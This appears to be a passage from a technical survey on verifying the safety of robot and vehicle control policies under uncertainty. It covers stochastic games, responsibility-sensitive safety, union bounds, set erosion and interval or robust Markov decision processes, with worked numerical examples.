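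However, they have no useful proof that the results carry over from the trees to the networks. Their theorem says that the risk can rise by at most the number of steps times the rate at which the trees and networks disagree. This is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. They also estimate that errors in the fitted process could raise the collision risk for seven drones by as much as 1.68 percentage points, and conclude that the risk would stay below 1%. But the computed risk is 0.41%, so the total could reach about 2.1%. The best evidence for the low collision risk is the simulation of the original networks, which uses neither the trees nor PRISM. All the results assume that the drones start at positions chosen uniformly at random on the grid.

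### Teams that fail without an opponent

If the other agents' networks are available, a worst-case verifier can include them in its query, as Hosseini and colleagues do for agents with memory, and leave only the rest of the environment nondeterministic. But Marzari and colleagues list multi-agent systems as one of the two main open challenges in verifying learned policies.

Marzari and Marchesini estimate how often each agent in a team violates its own requirement and report the highest rate, which lets them analyse the agents separately but can understate the risk to the team. If five agents each have a violation rate of 1%, the probability that at least one violates its requirement can be as high as 5%. Separate checks can also miss joint failures, such as two robots moving into the same gap when either could have done so safely alone.

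*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) looks for failures of cooperation directly. Each agent has a network that estimates how much reward the agent can still expect. The agents share a reward, so their estimates should roughly agree. If one estimate is 100 and another is 20, the agents probably have incompatible expectations about what will happen. The method, DisQ, runs a test only if the estimates differ by more than a set amount at the start. In most configurations of four simulated environments, DisQ exposed more failures than random testing or a genetic algorithm, but it can miss problems that develop later in a run.

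### Players with objectives of their own

In a stochastic game, players with their own objectives choose actions, and the next state is drawn from a distribution that depends on those actions. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, analyses such games. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the second player is an opponent, while random events keep their probabilities. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) also covers games in which players choose at the same time and have different objectives that need not conflict.

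If our robot's policy is fixed and there is one other player, the game becomes an MDP in which only that player has choices. A verifier can compute the actions that best serve the player's objective, and then the collision risk if the player takes them. But knowing the objective may not be enough to predict the player's behaviour.

Suppose two robots reach a narrow doorway at the same time, and each can go or wait. A robot gets 1 if it goes alone, 0 if it waits, and −9 if both go and collide. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. This game has three:

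- The first robot goes and the second waits.
- The second robot goes and the first waits.
- Each robot goes with probability 0.1, independently of the other.

The collision risk is 0 in the first two equilibria and 0.01 in the third. Suppose our robot's policy is always to go. If the other robot knows this, it waits. If the other robot instead expects ours to wait, it also goes and a collision is certain, even though the objectives are the same in both cases.

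*Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) looks for equilibria with a high total payoff in games where agents perceive their surroundings through neural networks. It shows that the standard exact method, which works backwards from the last step, can produce arbitrarily bad equilibria, and proposes an approximation instead.

*Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025) describes a zero-sum game between a car and a pedestrian. The car has only a neural network's estimate of whether the pedestrian intends to cross. The pedestrian knows the full state and tries to make a crash as likely as possible. Real pedestrians do not want to be hit, but a driving strategy that keeps the risk low against this pedestrian also keeps it low against any other pedestrian in the model.

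### Who chooses first

When both chance and an opponent affect the outcome, the risk depends on what the opponent knows when it chooses. Suppose a crash occurs if the opponent's choice of heads or tails matches the toss of a fair coin. The worst-case probability of a crash is 1/2 if the opponent must choose before seeing the result of the toss, and 1 if it can choose afterwards.

- If the opponent chooses before the toss, either choice matches with probability 0.5, so the risk is 0.5.
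- If the opponent sees the coin first, it can always match it, so the risk is 1.

In the first case, the verifier averages the crash risk over the coin for each choice and then takes the maximum. In the second, it takes the maximum for each side of the coin and then averages. If a crash requires three matches in a row, the risk is 0.125 in the first case and 1 in the second. A plain SMT query has one variable for the coin and another for the choice, and the solver sets both. It returns SAT in all of these cases, which shows only that a crash is possible.

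In an MDP, the adversary chooses before the random outcome of the current step, but it sees the current state, which may contain the results of earlier random events. A modeller can therefore give it too much information by accident. Suppose the model draws the robot's sensor error in one step and lets a pedestrian move in the next. The adversary can then time the pedestrian's move to exploit an error that no real pedestrian could see. The computed maximum risk is still a valid upper bound, but it may be far too high.

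The order in which agents move also determines whether a policy benefits from acting at random. A robot that dodges left or right with equal probability escapes half the time from a pursuer that must choose a side at the same moment, but never from one that can see the robot's move before choosing.

### Assuming reasonable conduct

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors keep the worst-case treatment but restrict what other drivers may do. Their model, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into formulas. For two cars in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

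d = v·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or 0 if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate by up to a, and it then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The first three terms are the distance the rear car may travel before it stops, and the last is the front car's shortest stopping distance.

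If the gap falls below d, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes until the gap is safe again. The gap was just long enough when the danger began, so this response prevents a collision. The argument applies to every dangerous period, and no collision can occur outside one, so the rear car never hits the front car. With several cars nearby, the policy computes a separate acceleration limit for each one and applies the strictest.

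The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B, and the rear car cannot determine how hard the front car can brake. The table shows the effect of B when both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 4 m/s². The last column assumes cars 4.5 metres long.

| Hardest braking assumed (m/s²) | Safe distance (m) | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48.2 | 1,370 |
| 8 | 56.5 | 1,180 |
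| 10 | 61.5 | 1,090 |
| No limit | 81.5 | 840 |

A higher B covers more drivers but lets fewer cars use the road. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors want regulators to set such values. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) objects that widely varying driving conditions make it hard to keep cars safe without restricting them too much. For example, if a wet road reduces b from 4 to 3 m/s², the safe distance for B = 8 m/s² grows from 56.5 to about 77 metres.

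Another objection is that RSS guarantees something weaker than safety. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) points out that a car that follows the rules will not be responsible for an accident but may still be in one. RSS can also assign blame wrongly. According to *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), a car can be held responsible under RSS for departing from the prescribed response even if doing so helped other road users.

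### Predictions that widen after a surprise

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses a probabilistic model of a walking person but lets the robot lose confidence in it. In this model, the probability that the person takes step u is proportional to e^(βQ(u)), where the score Q(u) is higher the more directly the step leads to the person's presumed goal. A high β means that the person almost always takes the best step, and β = 0 makes all steps equally likely. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these by Bayes' rule after every step it observes.

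Suppose β is either 10 or 0.05, which the robot considers equally likely, and only two steps are possible, a direct one with a score of 0 and a sideways one with a score of −1. The probability of a sideways step is about 0.00005 if β = 10 and 0.49 if β = 0.05. After one sideways step, the probability that β = 10 falls from 50% to about 0.01%. The robot now expects another sideways step with probability 0.49 instead of 0.24, so it leaves more space.

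The planner combines these predictions with a worst-case bound on how far wind and other disturbances can push the robot off its planned path. It rejects any point on a path where the resulting collision probability exceeds 1%.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them with a simulated drone. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model, the adaptive drone generally stayed farther away from them than drones with β fixed at 10 or 0.05, and it arrived sooner. When people walked to an unexpected destination, all three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one arrived several seconds sooner.

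The 1% limit applies to each moment separately, so the risk over a whole path can be higher. Ten independent moments with a 1% risk each would give a total risk of 9.6%. The real moments are not independent, which makes the total smaller, but Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is too optimistic. They rely on the drone replanning as the risk becomes clearer. The predictions also widen only after the person has done something unexpected, which may be too late if the drone is already close. The method assumes that people do not react to the drone, the same assumption that causes robots to freeze in crowds. The tests involved only one person at a time, so they do not show whether the wider predictions would leave the drone a path through a crowd.

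## What can be proved when the probabilities are only partly known?

Suppose gusts come in storms that last a whole episode (one run of the robot from start to finish). One episode in ten is stormy, with a gust at every step, and the other nine are calm. Each step still has a gust with probability 0.1, so an engineer who counts gusts over many episodes gets the same figure as before. But the robot now hits the wall in every stormy episode, so its probability of collision within three steps is 0.1 instead of 0.001.

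The Markov chain gives the wrong answer because it treats gusts as independent. It can also overestimate the risk. Over 1,000 steps it gives a collision risk of 0.625, while the storms still cause a collision in only one episode in ten.

The model in this case lacks a variable for whether there is a storm. If the engineer adds it and draws its value at the start of each run, the model checker returns the correct 0.1, even though the policy can't observe the storm. Other errors come from the data. If gusts are independent and the engineer records 100 steps, the share of steps with a gust is below 0.1 in 45% of cases, and the computed risk is then too low. Conditions may also change, so probabilities measured in summer may not apply in winter. *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Badings, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty about how a run of the model will turn out from uncertainty about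 the model itself. An ordinary Markov chain represents only the first kind.

### Turning a worst-case proof into a probability

One remedy is to rely on probabilities as little as possible. Let A be a set of disturbance sequences. If a worst-case verifier proves that no sequence in A causes a failure, then every failure needs a sequence outside A, so

Pr(failure) ≤ Pr(the disturbances fall outside A).

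The engineer can choose A freely. A larger set lowers the right-hand side but makes the proof harder.

For noise without a maximum size, A can contain all sequences in which every value stays within some cut-off. The risk is then at most the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the noise exceeds the cut-off. This rule, known as the union bound, also applied to the earlier cut-offs at three and five standard deviations. For Gaussian noise in one variable over 1,000 steps, a proof with a cut-off of 4.89 standard deviations limits the risk to about 0.001. For a million steps, the cut-off only has to rise to 6.11 to give the same limit. The union bound doesn't require independence, but the engineer has to know the probability of values so extreme that they occur about once in a million steps or less, and few data sets contain any.

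For gusts, A can limit the number of disturbances instead. The constraint g₀ + … + g₉ ≤ 2, which allows at most two gusts, makes the ten-step query UNSAT. If gusts are independent, more than two occur in ten steps with probability 0.070, which is therefore a valid upper bound on the risk. The bound is nine times the exact risk of 0.0078 because calm steps usually separate the gusts and make them harmless.

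A better choice of A gives a tighter bound. Every collision ends with three gusts in a row or with the pattern gust, calm, gust, gust. If the query forbids these two patterns, it is UNSAT at every horizon. Within ten steps, the first pattern can start at eight steps and the second at seven, so the union bound gives 8 · 0.001 + 7 · 0.0009 = 0.0143, less than twice the exact risk.

The UNSAT results remain valid if gusts come in storms, and only the probability must be recalculated. With whole-episode storms, three or more gusts occur in ten steps with probability 0.1, which is also the true risk. If the engineer knows only that each step has gust probability 0.1, and not how gusts are related, the expected number of gusts in ten steps is still 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability of three or more is at most 1/3. The risk can come close to this limit. It is 0.3 if the wind blows during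 steps 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, with probability 0.1 for each period and never in more than one of them.

### Set erosion

A proof with a cut-off has to cover noise that pushes in the same direction at almost full strength in every step. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024), in *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems*, avoid this with a method they call set erosion. Their systems have the form

x′ = f(x, d) + w,

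where w is random noise and d is a disturbance about which only the range is known. They compare each noisy run with a noise-free run that has the same starting state and the same values of d. The margins around the obstacles in the example of the one-wheeled vehicle came from this method. In general, it shrinks the safe region at each step t by a radius rₜ, and any worst-case method can then check the noise-free run against the smaller region. The noisy run has to stay within these radii at all steps up to T with probability at least 1 − δ. For a single state variable, the radius is

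rₜ = σ · √(1 + L² + L⁴ + … + L^(2(t−1))) · √(2 ln(2T/δ)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of Gaussian noise, or a similar measure for other noise, and L is again the limit on how much one step can multiply the distance between two states. The last factor comes from a union bound over the T steps. If one instead cuts off the noise and assumes the worst case within the cutoff, the middle factor becomes 1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1). This is never smaller than the original middle factor, because the square root of a sum of squares of nonnegative numbers is at most the sum of those numbers.

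One of the test systems is x′ = 0.99x + w, which starts at 0 and has Gaussian noise with variance 0.001. The table lists the radii that both formulas give for this system at a permitted risk of 0.001. The last column gives the deviation that x exceeds with probability 0.001 at the final step alone, so no valid radius for that step can be smaller.

| Steps | Cut-off and worst case | Set erosion | Lower limit for any method |
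|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.9 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| 200 | 13.9 | 1.13 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 17.0 | 1.21 | 0.74 |

Very low permitted risks require only a slightly larger radius. Over 100 steps, a permitted risk of one in a million requires a radius of 1.29 instead of 1.03.

The tighter radius requires w to be independent from step to step. If w keeps the same value for a whole episode, as in a storm, x after 100 steps is about 63 times that value, and x exceeds 1.03 in 61% of episodes. The cut-off radius of 9.9 still holds. Set erosion also requires that the noise average zero and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

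Liu and colleagues also verified a version of the one-wheeled vehicle with a permitted risk of 0.01%, over up to 500 steps. After they shrank the safe region, the tool Fossil found a barrier certificate for the noise-free vehicle. All 20,000 simulated noisy runs avoided the obstacles, but this result would also be unsurprising if the true risk were 0.015%, which is above the permitted level.

In continuous time there are infinitely many moments, so a union bound over steps is impossible. In their follow-up work, Liu and colleagues bound the whole run at once, with an argument similar to the one for supermartingales. This bound is very loose over long periods for systems that keep returning to their course, so they divide the period into short intervals, bound each one separately and apply the union bound to the intervals. In one example with 200 intervals, this reduces the main factor in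 the radius from about 148 to 3.3.

Engineers can also use set erosion to design controllers. *Trajectory Optimization of Stochastic Systems under Chance Constraints via Set Erosion* (2025) plans a noise-free path inside the smaller region, so the planner does not have to handle the noise directly.

### A gust probability between 0.05 and 0.2

If gusts are random but the engineer knows only that their probability lies between 0.05 and 0.2, the model is an interval MDP. Robust value iteration then puts the risk of a collision within ten steps between about 0.001 and 0.058. The risk varies by a factor of 59 when the gust probability varies by a factor of 4, because a collision requires at least three gusts and so the risk grows roughly with the cube of the gust probability.

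Averages are much less sensitive to the exact probabilities. Badings gives the example of a drone that covers 45, 50 or 55 km in half an hour, depending on whether the wind is strong, medium or weak. If each is equally likely, the drone covers 100 km in an hour on average. If the probability of strong wind can be anything from 0.2 to 0.5, and that of weak wind anything from 0.15 to 0.4, the average is still at least 96.5 km.

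The upper bound of 0.058 holds even if the gust probability varies, as long as the probability of the next gust, given the past, stays between 0.05 and 0.2. This is because the adversary may choose a new value from the interval at every step, based on everything that has happened so far. The bound therefore covers mild spells of windy weather but not the storms, where one gust makes the next certain and one calm step rules gusts out. An interval that covers the storms has to run from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to the worst-case treatment.

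### Learning intervals from data

An engineer can obtain such an interval by counting the recorded steps that had a gust. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(2/β)/(2N)) on either side of the observed share, where N is the number of observations and β is the permitted probability that the interval misses the true value. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the probabilities under which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. The table assumes that 10% of the recorded steps had a gust and uses 95% confidence.

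| Recorded steps | Clopper–Pearson interval | Ten-step risk | Hoeffding interval | Ten-step risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.049 to 0.176 | 0.0009 to 0.041 | 0 to 0.236 | 0 to 0.092 |
| 1,000 | 0.082 to 0.120 | 0.0043 to 0.013 | 0.057 to 0.143 | 0.0015 to 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.094 to 0.106 | 0.0065 to 0.0092 | 0.086 to 0.114 | 0.0050 to 0.011 |

The confidence level is separate from the risk. If many engineers each recorded 100 steps, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true gust probability, and the risk bounds computed from those intervals would be valid. A model with many unknown probabilities needs higher confidence in each interval. For an overall confidence of 99% with a million intervals, the union bound allows each interval an error probability of one in 100 million. Under Hoeffding's inequality, each interval then needs 3.6 times as much data as a single interval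 of the same width at 99% confidence.

These formulas assume independent observations. Suppose storms last whole episodes and an engineer records 100 steps of a single episode. The episode is calm with probability 0.9, and the data then contain no gusts. In that case the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0 to 0.036, which implies a ten-step risk below 0.0004, although the true risk is 0.1. One episode provides one independent observation of the weather, however many steps it has. If the engineer instead records 100 episodes and ten are stormy, the interval for the probability of a storm is 0.049 to 0.176. This is also a valid interval for the collision risk, because the robot collides in every storm and never otherwise.

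An estimated model offers weaker guarantees if it has no margin for estimation error. Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, considers all distributions within a certain distance of the observed one and computes the best policy against the worst of them. With high probability, the computed cost is an upper bound on the policy's actual cost. Ramani shows that models that use only the observed distribution also become accurate as data accumulate, but lack some of these guarantees when data are limited.

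Known structure can reduce the data required. If two obstacles move independently, an engineer can learn how each one moves instead of learning a distribution for every combination of their positions. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) uses such structure and gives a bound on worst-case performance. The bound is valid, with high confidence, after any number of interactions, so the learner can stop as soon as the bound is good enough.

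### Probabilities that are fixed and probabilities that change

An unknown probability may be constant, like the failure rate of a particular motor, or it may change during a run. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) calls these cases static and dynamic uncertainty. Under static uncertainty, the adversary has to use the same distribution every time the policy takes a given action in a given state, while under dynamic uncertainty it may choose a new one each time.

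For interval MDPs without a horizon, both assumptions give the same worst-case value if the policy is memoryless. The adversary always favours the most dangerous next states, and their ranking by danger stays the same, so the adversary gains nothing by changing its choice. With a fixed horizon, the ranking can change as time runs out, because a state that leads to failure slowly may no longer do so before the horizon. Badings therefore lets the adversary's choice depend on the step number. The difference does not matter for the robot, since a higher gust probability is always worse.

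In the storm example, the weather is fixed for the whole episode and affects all cells at once. This fits what Suilen and colleagues call a multi-environment MDP, a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions, one of which applies for the whole episode. Here there are two MDPs, with gust probabilities of 0 and 1. For a fixed policy, a verifier can analyze each MDP separately, which gives collision probabilities of 0 and 1. The maximum of 1 is uninformative, but the average weighted by how often storms occur is exactly 0.1.

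A policy designed for several environments benefits from memory, which can help it identify the environment it is in. For example, a robot that has just felt a gust could conclude that it is in a storm and head for shelter. Such policies can be hard to find. With two environments, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some policy reaches a goal with probability 1 in both, but for an arbitrary number of environments the problem is PSPACE-complete.

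If there are too many possible environments to list, an engineer can sample them. If a policy meets its requirement in the weather of 100 randomly selected days, the engineer can be 95% confident that it would do so on at least 97% of all days. Badings develops sampling methods of this kind that need no assumptions about how the conditions are distributed.

### Why independence between states helps and hurts

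Robust value iteration is fast because it finds the worst distribution for one state and action at a time. This works if the distribution chosen in one state does not restrict the choice in another, a property known as rectangularity. Interval MDPs have this property by definition, since each transition has its own interval. Real uncertainty often lacks it, because one unknown quantity, such as the weather or the mass of a drone, affects the transition probabilities in many states.

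Suppose a robot passes a post on its right and then one on its left, with a gust at each. A gust from the left pushes it into the first post, and a gust from the right pushes it into the second. The robot survives one bump but not two. Each gust comes from the left with the same unknown probability p, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Its risk of failure is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. In a rectangular model, the adversary can choose p = 0.9 at the first post and p = 0.1 at the second, so the computed maximum is 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81. This is a valid upper bound, but no single value of p produces it.

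Computing a policy's worst-case discounted reward is much harder when the possible probabilities at one state depend on those at another. Suilen and colleagues report that the computation takes polynomial time if the set of possible probabilities is convex and rectangular, meaning that each state's probabilities can vary independently, but is NP-hard in general if the set isn't rectangular.

One compromise is the s-rectangular model, in which the probabilities for different actions in the same state may depend on each other, but different states remain independent. The computation still takes polynomial time for convex sets, although the best policy may have to randomise. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) also covers several non-rectangular models with special structure. One, "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", limits how many of the probabilities may deviate from their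 estimates, much as the budget above limits the number of gusts.

### Unknown noise and an unknown mass

Badings's thesis combines learned intervals with the grouping of continuous states. The systems are linear, and the engineer has samples of the noise but does not know its distribution. Each action in the simplified model steers the system toward a fixed target point, and the noise then moves the system away. The method adds each noise sample to the target point, counts how many results land in each group of states and computes a probability interval from each count.

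The method uses the resulting interval MDP to compute lower and upper bounds on the best probability of reaching the goal safely. If the lower bound meets the requirement, the method returns a policy. If the upper bound is below the requirement, more data will not help unless the engineer also changes the groups. Otherwise, the method collects more samples and tries again.

For a simulated spacecraft that had to dock safely, the method used a model with 1.6 million transitions to find a policy with a success probability of at least 0.80, at an overall confidence of 99%. When a standard controller first stabilised the spacecraft, a model with 280,000 transitions was enough to guarantee 0.79. But in another task, the stabilising controller steered towards the unsafe region, and the guaranteed probability fell to 0.007.

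The formula for the intervals makes no assumption about the shape of the noise distribution. It is in effect the Clopper–Pearson formula with the permitted error divided by the number of samples, and this division makes the intervals wider than necessary. Badings notes that later work recommends the ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval instead.

An extension covers unknown physical constants, such as the mass of a drone that weighs somewhere between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. Because the drone's next state depends on its mass, each gust leads to a set of possible next states, and the intervals have to account for the whole set. The resulting model is rectangular, so it allows the drone's mass to change from one step to the next. The guarantee is valid for a drone of constant mass but may be looser than necessary.

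### Use with neural policies

Cut-offs and budgets only add constraints on the disturbances, so they work with any SMT query about a neural policy. Learned intervals are also easy to use if the model is finite. The network fixes the action in each state, as in COOL-MC, which leaves a Markov chain with interval probabilities. According to Suilen and colleagues, PRISM and Storm support basic analysis of interval MDPs. Bacci and Parker have verified neural policies with interval MDPs, but their intervals represent uncertainty about which action the network selects, not about the environment.

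Set erosion is harder to apply. In the examples of Liu and colleagues, the vehicle has a hand-designed controller, and the controller for the masses connected by springs solves an optimisation problem at each step. A ReLU network with a continuous output, such as a steering angle, can amplify small differences only by a limited factor, so a verifier could compute L for the whole loop. A policy that selects from a list of actions has no such limit in general. Near a tie between "left" and "right", slight noise can change the action and send the noisy run far from the noise-free one.

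*TubeDAgger* (2025) describes a related technique that does cover neural policies. The technique encloses a system's likely runs in a tube and gives a statistical guarantee that they stay inside, without needing the system's equations. It too relies on limits to how quickly nearby runs can separate.

Badings proposes training a policy by reinforcement learning and then using the grouped model to obtain a guarantee for it. A ReLU network with a continuous output is linear within each of many regions of the state space. Badings therefore suggests that the thesis's method for a single linear controller could extend to such policies, but leaves this for future work.
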